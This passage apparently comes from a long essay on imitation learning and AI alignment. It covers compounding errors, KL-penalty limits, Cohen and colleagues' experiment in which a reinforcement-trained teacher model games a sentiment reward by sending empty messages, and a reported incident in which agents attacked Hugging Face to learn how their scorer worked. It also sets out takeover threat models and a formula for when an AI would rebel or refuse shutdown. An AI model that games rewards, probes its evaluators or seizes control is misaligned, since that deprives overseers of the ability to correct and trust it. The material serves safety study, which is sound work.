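The car that drifts towards the verge, described earlier, is an example of compounding errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose an imitator disagrees with the human with probability ε in the situations the human meets, a task takes T steps, and each step can cost at most 1. The expected extra cost of using the imitator is then at most

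$$\varepsilon T^2$$

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps it can affect. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the limit is an average of 10 mistakes, whereas a system whose mistakes had no effect on later steps would average only 0.1.

The limit is realistic in at least some cases. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training it uses the correct previous item, but afterwards it uses its own prediction. One wrong item can make all the later ones wrong until a second mistake happens to correct the sequence. With the same ε and T, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

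Their remedy, DAgger, collects corrective data. Engineers train an imitator on the human's records, then let it act and note the situations it gets into. The human marks what she would have done in each, the engineers add her answers to the data and retrain, and the cycle repeats. If the imitator ends up disagreeing with her with probability ε in the situations that it meets itself, the extra cost is at most

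$$u\,\varepsilon\,T$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the human takes over afterwards. When the cost simply counts disagreements, u is at most 1 and the limit for the example falls from 10 to 0.1. When a mistake is hard to recover from, as when the car goes off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that ordinary cloning can often avoid the quadratic growth without any corrections. They assume that the developer trains on log-loss and that one of the candidate models matches the human exactly. The number of candidates also must not grow with the length of the task, which is reasonable if the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Finally, the human must always do the same thing in the same situation. If the total payoff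 of a sequence lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator falls short of the human by at most

$$\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is again the number of candidates and n the number of recorded sequences. With a million candidates, 10,000 sequences and a δ of 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 1.5 per cent of R. It depends on the length of the task only through R, so it grows in proportion to T if every step has its own payoff and not at all if the total is fixed.

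The improvement comes from comparing whole sequences. The older argument starts from the average error per step and assumes that each error could spoil every step after it. Foster and his co-authors instead calculate the chance that the imitator and the human disagree anywhere in the sequence. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

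The official doesn't meet the last condition, because she refers 80 out of 100 similar files and approves the other 20. For people like her, the shortfall can shrink as slowly as one over the square root of the number of records, so halving it may take four times as many records instead of twice as many. In the worst case, the number of records needed again grows with the square of the task's length.

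So compounding errors are manageable for work that people can record or supervise. But DAgger corrects the imitator only in situations it reaches while the human is watching, and the better bound covers only the kind of task the human recorded.

### Letting people choose the explanation

If training data can't settle how an AI should extend a policy to new situations, perhaps people can. Paul Christiano proposed a way for them to do this in *Learning the prior* (2020), and Beth Barnes described a simplified version, called imitative generalisation, the next year.

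The idea is to search for a written explanation of the data, *z*, that people find plausible and that would help them predict the data. In symbols, the developers look for the *z* that maximises

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

Here P_H(z) is how likely a person thinks explanation *z* is before seeing the data. The sum measures how well she would predict each recorded decision *y* from the file *x* if she believed *z*. People then use the best-scoring explanation to answer new questions.

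In the earlier example of the official's relatives, "she refuses incomplete applications" and "she refuses relatives" predict the files equally well, so the sum is the same for both. A neural network might learn the rule about relatives because a surname is easier to detect than a missing document. People would probably find the rule about incomplete applications much more plausible, perhaps by 50 to 1, so they would choose it and approve a complete application from a cousin.

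People can't do this for every case, so another model learns to imitate their judgements. The developers can ask people about a random sample of the new cases, so this model trains on the same kind of question it will have to answer. It doesn't have to extrapolate, because the explanation does that instead. In effect, the method supplies Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions without anyone writing them down.

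Christiano's idea remains a research proposal. An explanation of everything in a language model's training text would be far too long to read, so people would need AI help to judge it. A powerful search might also find explanations that merely persuade people, or that contain hidden instructions for the model that uses them. One condition for safety, suggested in the discussion of *notes on learning the prior*, a later explanation of the idea, is that developers can restrict the model to acting only on knowledge that people can interpret, but no one yet knows how to guarantee this.

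The method would also be limited by people's judgement. They would have to guess whether the official would stay honest if offered total control, which is the same sort of guess that Barnett and Grilo made. The AI would then behave as people expected her to, even if they were wrong about her.

### What it takes to cope with any change

A more encouraging result is the theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model describes what affects what, well enough to predict the result of interfering. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to make good decisions straight away she has to know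 how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that approving a sound building is worth 1, approving an unsound one costs 1, and refusing is worth 0. A good agent approves when a building is more likely than not to be sound. The researcher tells it that builders have made the building sound with probability *r* and otherwise left it alone, then raises *r* until the agent switches from refusing to approving. If *q* is the usual share of sound buildings, the switch comes when

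$$r + (1-r)\,q = 0.5$$

An agent that switches when *r* reaches 0.375 must be acting as though *q* were 0.2. Richens and Everitt combine many such switches to recover the probabilities and which variables influence which. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate.

To run the treasury well, the permit AI must understand how it works. But Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model of an environment is enough to pursue any goal in it, so an embezzler could use the same model. This fits the earlier objection to Wyeth that skill could generalise further than restraint.

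The theorem also covers prediction, so it applies to an AI whose goal is to match the official's decisions. An AI that matched her under every possible change would have to have learned the causes of her decisions. It couldn't rely on yellow notes or the presence of auditors, because some of the changes would remove them. This strongly suggests that an exact copy would share her reasons in some form, not just her outputs.

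However, the theorem assumes the agent is already robust and does not show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Their proof also assumes the agent can cope with an enormous range of changes, including interference with every variable in the environment. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned only part of the model. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment in ways that matter to the agent's goal, whereas decisions in governing do. They think they could extend the proof to cover such decisions.

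A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), adds that an agent that aims only for the best immediate result of each action can act optimally without having learned how the world changes from one step to the next. So even perfect performance one step at a time is poor evidence that an agent understands those changes.

### An imitator that asks for help

A learner could decline to choose between the two planners from the start of this section. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed does this. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives that action, and with the remaining probability it asks her what to do. It gives each model a weight, which it updates as it sees her choices, and ranks the models by weight at every step. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total for that model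 and those ranked above it. With weights of 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005 and an α of 0.01, the first three models are plausible. If both planners are plausible, the imitator is certain to ask, because the limited planner gives B a probability of 0 and the unlimited one gives A a probability of 0.

If the true model of the demonstrator starts with weight *w*, the chance that it ever drops out of the serious set is at most α/*w*. While it is in the set, the imitator can't be more likely than the demonstrator to take an action, because the imitator always uses the lowest probability given by any model in the set. So if an official would certainly turn down the state, her imitator won't take it either, unless the true model has dropped out. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's as it asks questions less often.

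One example is a travel agency whose three clients want restaurant recommendations and leave if these clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator considers 531,441 models of the agent who makes the recommendations. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her for help about 487 times per run, or in 1.5 per cent of steps, and no client left.

That is much better than the theory guarantees. The theorem on asking limits the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking. If the models in this example start with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is far too large to restrict a run of 32,768 steps. The limit also grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/*w*, so if the true model is ten times less likely at the start, the limit is about 10,000 times larger. The guarantee about dangerous events is similarly loose over long periods. As an event becomes less likely with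 the demonstrator in charge, the limit on its probability with the imitator in charge also falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

The assumptions are demanding too. The true model must be among those the imitator considers, and Cohen and colleagues admit that no computer model will match a real person exactly. They suspect that a close approximation would be enough but haven't proved it. The developers must also set α well below *w*, whose value they don't know. The strongest results also require the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. That wasn't true in the permit example, where the government gave the AI some departments it had never offered to the official.

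She would also have to stay available as long as the AI was running. If it asked whether to take control of the state and she said yes, it would do so, because asking for help deals only with the copying question.

The main obstacle now is computation. In the later paper, Cohen, Hutter and others recommend this kind of imitator as a replacement for the KL penalty, but they have no tractable way to run it exactly, so any practical version would have to approximate it. One option is to train several imitators and consult the human when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Menda and others (2019) in which an imitator built on this principle was more robust.

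Such a group gives a warning only if its members differ in ways that affect the choice. Several networks trained on the same permit files may all have the same inductive bias. If each had learned the official's planning without her restraint, they would all choose to take over the state, and none would send her a question. Developers could try to prevent this by including models with more restraint than the records require, but she would then have more questions to answer.

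## Where more than human power would come from

The permit AI becomes powerful because the government keeps putting it in charge of more departments, which requires no unusual talent from the AI. But many people who fear an AI takeover have in mind a system that outthinks everybody, and it isn't obvious how an imitator would become one when its training rewards it only for matching people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. A predictor could do a little better by simulating someone more capable, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* concedes that even then it couldn't exceed what some conceivable human could do.

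Developers could try to exceed this limit by running human-like thought on a larger scale, by letting the system keep learning after training, or by training it further with rewards. Each of these could make the system less like a human.

### Faster, more numerous and better informed

The smallest gain is in reliability. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, imitators that beat humans usually do so by carrying out the same actions faster and smoothing out human inconsistency. The official refers 80 out of 100 applications that lack a survey. An imitator that always took its most probable action would refer all 100, and would do better than her if referring is the right thing to do. The same habit would stop it from taking over the state if it gave that action a probability of only 1 per cent. But it would also lose her rare acts of courage, such as defying a dishonest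 minister when there is only a one in five chance that she would.

Speed and copying would also add power. An imitator that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would get through a year of human thought in under nine hours, and a developer could run as many copies as the available computers allowed.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, argued in January 2023 that we face a dilemma about the first AI that can do almost any task, including long ones, at least as well as a competent person. If it works internally much as humans do, it can quickly become far more capable than a human. If it doesn't, people will find it hard to understand what it is trying to do. He accepts that there is a range of cases in between. He counts an AI as working like a human if it shares most of whatever produces human abilities, much of which nobody yet understands. It needn't get angry or be slow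 at arithmetic.

He expects fast growth in the first case because biology sets limits that software need not have. A person can combine only the ideas in her own head. If 10,000 specialists each have 1,000 ideas that nobody else has, those ideas can form about 5 billion pairs in separate heads. In a single mind they could form about 50 trillion, which is 10,000 times as many. Most of the pairs would be worthless, but a mind that noticed the useful ones would have a great advantage over the specialists. Benson-Tilsen adds that a productive habit of thought, which one scientist may acquire only after years of private struggle, could be copied at once into ten thousand minds. People also die too soon to find out whether they are good at choosing problems that take a lifetime to solve, whereas a mind that lasted long enough could learn from several such choices.

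Running an exact copy of the official faster leaves only the template question. Dai's point that her judgement may fail in unfamiliar conditions makes that question harder. Pooling the knowledge of 10,000 people is different, because nobody has ever had a mind like that. Some of the official's good conduct may depend on her limits. She refers doubtful files to a colleague because he knows things she doesn't. A version of her that knew everything he knew would not have that reason to consult him, and might lose the habit of letting other people check her work.

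On the other side of the dilemma, an AI's abilities come from somewhere other than human thought, and Benson-Tilsen thinks people could not understand such an AI the way they understand one another. A coffee cup means much the same to me as it does to you, so I can make sense of what you do with one by consulting my own mind. People could still learn the AI's habits by watching it, and this might be good enough while its situation stayed the same. Once the situation changed, their rules of thumb would stop working, and they could not consult their own minds instead. Benson-Tilsen expects any very capable mind to go through many such changes.

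He acknowledges two ways this might be wrong. Law, negotiation and mathematical proof constrain behaviour whatever happens inside the agent, so they could make even an alien mind somewhat predictable. Some AIs might also be easy for people to understand even though they share little with us.

The dilemma is especially awkward for anyone who hopes that imitators will be safe because they are like people. A system enough like a human mind to justify that hope might also become powerful very quickly. A system that merely matched human outputs could avoid this, but people would have less reason to trust their intuitions about it. A way out, if there is one, would be a system that shares enough of the human mind for people to understand it but lacks something that lets human minds grow. Steven Byrnes thinks that pure imitators lack such a thing.

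### Learning over months and years

After twenty years the official is much better at her job than when she started. An imitator trained on the whole record could learn to decide as she did in her first year or her twentieth. Byrnes argued in March 2026 that it could not learn from the record how to improve as she had, at least not well enough to keep improving for years in a field its training never covered.

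Developers normally stop changing a language model's parameters before people use it. Anything it learns afterwards has to fit into its context, the text it can see while it works. Byrnes contrasts this with systems that keep changing their own parameters as they learn. His first example is the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Suppose developers train an imitator on this program's progress from random to expert play in Breakout over a million steps, then freeze the imitator's parameters and ask it to improve in the same way. It would have to do with a fixed network what the program did by changing its own network a million times.

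Byrnes agrees that an ideal imitator, one that could consider every possible program, would succeed. One of those programs would be the deep Q network with its learning procedure included, and enough data would single it out. Real training searches a much narrower set, the functions that a network of a given design can compute with fixed parameters, and settles on the closest match. Byrnes doesn't think letting the model write out its reasoning first would help. He says the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to carry them out, and a developer who does that is running the learning algorithm instead of imitating it.

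Byrnes applies this to a man called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today. It can also imitate Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, because plenty of people who know the subject have written about it. But Byrnes thinks it cannot imitate the process by which Joe gets from one state to the other. He therefore would not expect a group of such models, sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of a hundred years, to develop new sciences, though he would expect a group of human geniuses to do so.

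This weakens the case for imitators as a source of great power, and it is a problem for Cole Wyeth, who hopes to get both ability and safety from a faithful copy of one person. In an exchange with Wyeth, Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero would train until its rating reached 2,500, about grandmaster level, and then stop. An imitator would see how AlphaZero's play had developed at every stage up to that point. It would then have to continue the improvement by itself, with no further changes to its own parameters, until it reached 3,500. On the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,500 would score about 99.7 per cent against one rated 2,500. Byrnes was very confident that the imitator would fail.

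Wyeth first answered that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. He thought AlphaZero needed its complicated machinery only because it started from nothing. Byrnes replied that copying how AlphaZero plays at one moment is easy, but copying how it improves is much harder.

Gwern Branwen described how a language model could do the same kind of learning in Go. It would write out a board position as a few hundred tokens, with an estimate of how good each move is. It would then write out the positions after the 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each, about 200 boards in all, and use them to correct the first estimate. Training on the corrected estimates would improve its next guesses. Byrnes largely accepted this because the scheme changes the model's parameters. It adds a learning system to the imitator, which he had said a developer would need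 to do.

Wyeth later said that a future imitator would pass the chess test if it could use a chess simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero. He also explained that he wants better algorithms that imitate a person faithfully over longer periods, and so learn as she does, without adding a different kind of learning. He thinks this faces much the same obstacles as continual learning in language models generally. If nobody overcomes them, he thinks AI will remain bad at handling new situations and therefore less dangerous. If somebody does, he sees no reason for imitators to be far behind.

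That last step is the weakest part of his reply. Byrnes argues that if no human had ever played Go, an imitator would have nothing to copy, but AlphaZero would learn the game anyway. Other kinds of AI could therefore become good at handling new situations while imitators still could not. But Byrnes hasn't shown that imitators will never manage it. His argument is about what is practical with present designs, and he doesn't measure how much learning a fixed network can reproduce.

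### Long contexts, notes and retraining

Critics have suggested several ways for a language model to keep learning. One is a longer context, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has mentioned as a possible solution. Byrnes answers with another thought experiment, in which a model is given a giant textbook of a science quite unlike anything in its training data and asked to criticise and extend the field. He is sure it would fail, because he thinks a model can use concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its parameters.

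There is some evidence on the other side. Researchers have trained networks on the histories of other systems that were learning by reward, a method called algorithm distillation. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) explains that the resulting network can improve at a task without any change to its parameters. It also reports that long-term progress requires very long contexts, which use a prohibitive amount of memory. Ma, Zheng and Xiao therefore add a second network that compresses the history into a memory of fixed size. The system eventually performs as well as the standard version while using a much shorter context.

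After reading three papers of this type, Byrnes concluded that the central idea doesn't really work and that the authors oversell their results. Even if the results are accepted as reported, matching the standard version is different from passing the AlphaZero test, which requires the imitator to go well beyond anything in the histories it copied.

Another suggestion is to let the model keep notes. One commenter described an agent that records a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up when needed. The commenter said that such a database could in principle grow to hold the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet, and that it would be arbitrary to deny that this was learning. Byrnes considers this storing information, as distinct from acquiring new ways of understanding the world. He says no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the expert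 she could become after twenty years in a field.

Their dispute over the word "learning" matters little for safety, because a system that could make good use of a thousand new textbooks would be powerful whatever anyone called it. Their substantive disagreement is over whether a model with fixed parameters could use those textbooks. Somebody could test that with a short book about one invented field.

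The remaining proposal is retraining, in which the model learns something in its context, writes it up, and trains on what it wrote, so that the knowledge ends up in its parameters. Another commenter pointed to a February 2026 method that speeds this up by having a second network predict the parameter changes directly from past experience. Byrnes accepts that repeated retraining could count as real continual learning if it worked, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train themselves on them. When someone cited a recent success in mathematics, he replied that the system had relied on a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed.

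Retraining can add knowledge, but it may gradually replace the person being imitated. Suppose the permit AI retrains every night, and each time its own latest decisions replace a randomly chosen 1 per cent of the training data. After a year, only about 2.6 per cent of the data would still be the official's. The AI would still be minimising the same log-loss, so it would formally remain an imitator, but it would mostly be imitating itself. Any small departure from her character could enter the data used in the next round of training. Keeping her at work and recording her decisions would help, as long as she dealt with the same new problems as the AI.

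Even then it would be hard to tell whether the AI was drifting or growing. People's values also change over twenty years in a job, and an exact copy of her would change too. Nobody could say which of the AI's changes she would have gone through unless she had spent those years in the same position.

Retraining an imitator to maximise a score is riskier still. Byrnes imagines an AI that learns Pac-Man by imitating players who are nice to the ghosts. If its developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, with the game's score as the reward, it will soon stop being nice to the ghosts. Cohen and Hutter's opening argument then no longer applies to the AI.

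### Reward on top of imitation

The KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to its human-like predictor during reward training. Written out, with π for the new policy and π₀ for the predictor, the developers maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

where *r*(*x*) is the reward for the output *x*. The sum is the KL divergence from π to π₀. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best policy in closed form, which with β included is

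$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the predictor's probability for each output by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward.

If the predictor gives an action a probability of exactly 0, the action stays impossible however large the reward. A probability of one in a million gives much less protection. Suppose the reward for that action exceeds the reward for any alternative by 20β. The exponential then multiplies the action's probability by about 485 million relative to the others, and the best policy takes it 99.8 per cent of the time. A developer who relies on the penalty therefore needs the predictor to give extremely low probabilities to everything the trusted person would never do.

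Cohen and colleagues show that a good predictor may not do this. Suppose the official would never move the treasury's money to her own account, but her imitator gives that action a probability of 0.1 per cent. The KL divergence from the official to the imitator is about 0.001, so the imitation is nearly perfect by the usual measure. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator receives no penalty. But the divergence from that agent to the official is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something she never does. The developer needed this divergence to be small, but imitation training minimises the one from the official to the imitator.

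The imitator gives real probability to such actions because it is honest about what it doesn't know. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which, like the predictor in Christiano's demon argument, considers every explanation and favours the shorter ones. Take any explanation of the official and add a clause: from the day the treasury first gives the AI access to its accounts, do whatever earns the most reward. Until that day the altered explanation predicts exactly what the original predicts, so no record can count against it. It differs only in being longer, and the extra length in binary digits is at most

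$$\Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes something. *E* is the event that has never happened before, such as the opening of the accounts, and *U* is the agent's goal, which takes very little code if it is just the sum of the rewards. The third term describes a number the program uses to decide when to stop searching. This number is the target reward *v* multiplied by ξ, the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. Cohen and colleagues say this term is harder to interpret, but *v* can be chosen to make the number simple, though this may reduce the reward. The constant *d* covers a few lines of code for the search.

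So the imitator assigns at least roughly 2^(−Δ) of its total belief to the idea that the official will start maximising reward. By the theorem, for any target below the best achievable reward, some policy beats the target, and its KL divergence from the imitator over the whole of its remaining life has an upper bound proportional to Δ. If Δ were 40, the share of belief would be about one in a trillion, and the agent could switch to that policy with a total KL divergence of about 28. That total would not grow with the time the agent then spent in control of the treasury.

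The number of records does not appear in the formula. More experience helps only by making simple, unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They ask the reader to compare the simplest thing that happened to them for the first time last month with the simplest new thing in their second month of life. Designers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets but keep encountering road conditions missing from them.

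Replacing the KL penalty with a constraint on total variation distance would make matters worse. Only the actions that maximise reward would become more likely, even if the agent's starting point were the official herself.

The theorem proves that a dangerous policy can incur little penalty, but not that training will find it. The policy is dangerous only if nearly maximal reward is bad for people. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, because a clever enough agent could be sure of that reward only by taking control of whatever awards it.

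### A teacher who stops talking

Since no real system reasons as the ideal imitator does, Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They used the base model of Mixtral, a language model, to write conversations between a teacher and a student. They trained a second copy of Mixtral by reinforcement learning to write the teacher's lines in its place. For each of the student's replies, the second copy received a reward between 0 and 1, based on an automatic sentiment program's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

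They gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20, instead of the usual penalty per token. They had found a fixed penalty hard to tune, because it no longer restrained the agent once the agent discovered a good strategy, and a heavier penalty stopped the agent from learning anything.

With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and the sentiment program scored each one as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty messages take up so few tokens that the pair could fit in a great many replies, and the teacher even switched from double to single spacing to make room for more. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue, so further silence used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10, the teacher could not force complete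 silence, but it used nearly all of its budget to get as close as it could.

Cohen and colleagues then had another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 20 against the base model | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Budget of 10 against the base model | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
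| Budget of 20 against budget of 10 | Budget of 10, 82.3% | Budget of 10, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 roughly allows the agent to settle on a way of behaving that the base model would show in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations people collect for training. If they are right, Mixtral gave this behaviour a higher probability than it has among people, and the reward training exploited the difference.

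When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent at a budget of 10 and more frequent at 20. A developer who looked only at the average penalty per token would have seen it fall, even though the teacher's behaviour stayed as strange or got stranger.

This experiment supports most of the theory but leaves out one important step. The proof relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction. Silence is simple for other reasons, and happened to earn a high reward here. The experiment was also small, with three runs at the larger budget and four at the smaller, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. And a teacher going quiet is very different from an agent taking over a treasury. But the experiment does show that a modest departure from a human-like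 predictor, as measured by KL, can produce behaviour that is not human-like at all.

Two LessWrong commenters on the paper made points about how general the problem is. One wrote that if an AI can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations, it can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too, so it isn't clear why imitation should be the weaker guide. That might be true of the AI's best guess, but the problem in the theorem comes from the small probabilities around that guess, which the reward then magnifies. The other commenter compared the problem to the altered pictures that fool image classifiers, where an optimiser also searches for the worst case within a small permitted distance. He wondered whether it would help to check that an output looks normal at several scales, for instance token by token and in a summary. This might help with the silent lesson, because a summary of it would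 certainly look odd.

Cohen and colleagues admit that any penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour may also limit how far the system can surpass people, even when the imitator that asks for help replaces an ordinary predictor. They hope for a "decently-superhuman" AI that avoids catastrophe, which is less than many companies are aiming for.

### Whether to blame the imitation or the reward

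It would be useful to know which part of training is responsible when a real system misbehaves. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that their main motive seems to have been to learn how the program scoring their test worked, rather than to steal the answers. Reward training is an obvious possible cause, since an agent rewarded for high scores might well become interested in the scorer. But an agent could also have picked up that interest from human text, because people try to find out how examiners award marks and write about it.

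We cannot tell from METR's account which of these explanations is right. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, did not examine how the behaviour arose in training and could not run the main model involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run such models and search the training data for similar incidents. It also recommends experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Comparing the agent with its base model would be a good start. But even if the base model never behaved this way when tested, that would not settle the matter, because the reward might have strengthened a tendency too rare to show up.

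### Safety from weakness

In a comment on Cohen and Hutter's preprint, Barnett says he thinks imitators are probably safe, mainly because he doubts that imitation will give an AI godlike powers. Byrnes's argument suggests why it might not, since a system that cannot build up new knowledge over years is unlikely to surpass the people it copied. If both are right, pure imitators would be safe whatever their motives.

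One advantage of weakness over good motives is that developers can test for it. They can give the system a hard task and see whether it fails, which is informative as long as it isn't failing on purpose. They cannot test its motives by offering it control of a state to see whether it declines.

But the weakness may not last, so Barnett would not rely on it alone. If a company's imitator is too weak to be dangerous, it may also be too weak to be worth much, and the company will be tempted to add continual learning or more reinforcement learning. These would remove the weakness and, as the Pac-Man example suggests, could also damage the imitator's motives. Copying the imitator or running it faster would at least leave good motives intact.

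Weakness also protects against only some of the ways an AI could gain power. An AI that could never outwit a government might still accept control of one if people offered it, and the permit AI needs only to be competent at the jobs people keep giving it. When people hand over power like this, safety depends on the AI's motives, even if the AI is no cleverer than the official.

A weak imitator could still be useful for a while. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests using imitators as research assistants to help make other kinds of AI safe. Wyeth thinks that even if his imitators stopped improving, the remaining problem would be much more tractable. Whether they could help enough depends on how much of that research is work people already know how to do. If it needs ideas that nobody has had yet, the limit Byrnes describes would make imitators less useful for it as well as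 less dangerous.

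## Whether safety requires human-like generalisation

If an AI stops choosing as the permit official would, it is not necessarily dangerous. It might develop odd views about balconies and still turn down control of the state. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a powerful AI with strange motives would be fatal. Carlsmith replied in November 2025 in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which suggests that safety may require much less than a faithful copy of a person. He has a stake in the question because he has since joined Anthropic, where he works on Claude's values, though he says he speaks only for himself.

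He calls an AI's motives "human-like" if they use human concepts, whether or not the AI wants what people want. An AI that filled the universe with paperclips would qualify if its concept of a paperclip matched ours. Being human-like in this sense doesn't guarantee safety. Even an exact copy of the official might fight to avoid being switched off, while a less human-like system might not.

### The argument from strange drives

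Carlsmith reconstructs the book's central argument in four steps:

1. Anything like current training methods will give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour.
2. The world that such an AI would like most is worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world and so get what it most wants.
4. So if people build a superintelligence with such methods, it will take over and create a world that is worthless by human standards.

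Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with natural selection. Selection favoured people who had many children, but it did so through tastes for sex and sweet food. With better technology, people with the same tastes now use condoms and eat ice cream.

Carlsmith finds the first step plausible but far from certain. Our ancestors had no concept of reproductive success, so selection could not make them want it. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are before post-training begins, so these concepts are more likely to shape its motives. He also complains that pessimists count only bad cases as evidence. If an AI's bizarre behaviour in a new situation is evidence that alignment is hard, good behaviour in one should be evidence that it is easier.

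A reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares were very pessimistic before any of these cases, and that good behaviour from today's AIs is unsurprising on their view. This shows that their position is consistent, but it also means current behaviour can do little to confirm it.

When Carlsmith wrote the essay, he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI turning on people in pursuit of a truly alien goal. The AIs that misbehaved mostly had recognisable aims, such as finishing a task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face eight months later seem to fit this pattern, since they were apparently trying to find out how their test was scored. Their attack also shows that an AI with a recognisable aim can still be dangerous.

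He mainly disagrees about what follows from the first step. He thinks the argument comes from Yudkowsky's older claim that human value is fragile, so an AI's values have to be exactly right. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that this is true of an AI that shapes the entire future according to its own values. But he doesn't want anyone to build such an AI, and he points out that even one with perfect values would probably take over, though it would then use its power well. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks these could be much stranger without being dangerous.

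### Ambition and what outweighs it

Carlsmith describes an AI's temptation to seize power using four quantities. Satisfaction is how content the AI is with its best option other than rebelling. Ambition is how much it wants the power that a successful rebellion would bring. Inhibition is its aversion to the means it would have to use, and failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt.

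He leaves these in words, but a simple formula shows how they interact. If *p* is the chance of success, the AI rebels when

$$pA - (1-p)F - I > S$$

where *A* is ambition, *F* failure aversion, *I* inhibition and *S* satisfaction. Suppose the government wants the treasury back from the permit AI, which could lock the officials out instead. Let its ambition be 100, its failure aversion 50, its inhibition 30 and its satisfaction with handing over the treasury 40. It will rebel only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, it would hand over the treasury even with no inhibition at all.

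If success is certain, whether the AI hands over the treasury depends only on its inhibition, which has to be at least 60. If the developers aimed for 150 and their training produced only 90, the AI would still hand it over. An AI that was remaking the world to suit its own values would have no such margin for error.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mixture of preferences will have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some ambition, but not necessarily enough to act on. Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore the other factors that affect whether the AI acts only if they assume that taking over the world would require almost no sacrifice from it.

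He worries more that companies will deliberately make AIs ambitious, because they want AIs that can pursue a goal for years. But a customer who wants an AI to make money over the next ten years doesn't need it to care about the next million years. The AI could also pursue the goal only because someone told it to, and stop when told to stop.

### Judging actions and judging outcomes

Someone who wants there to be as few lies as possible would tell one today to prevent five tomorrow. Someone who judges each action by whether it is itself a lie would refuse, even if she could foresee that her honesty now would lead her to tell five lies later. Carlsmith would like AIs to treat instructions in this second way. An AI that is ordered to shut down should do so, because staying on would disobey the order, even if it would let the AI follow many more instructions in future.

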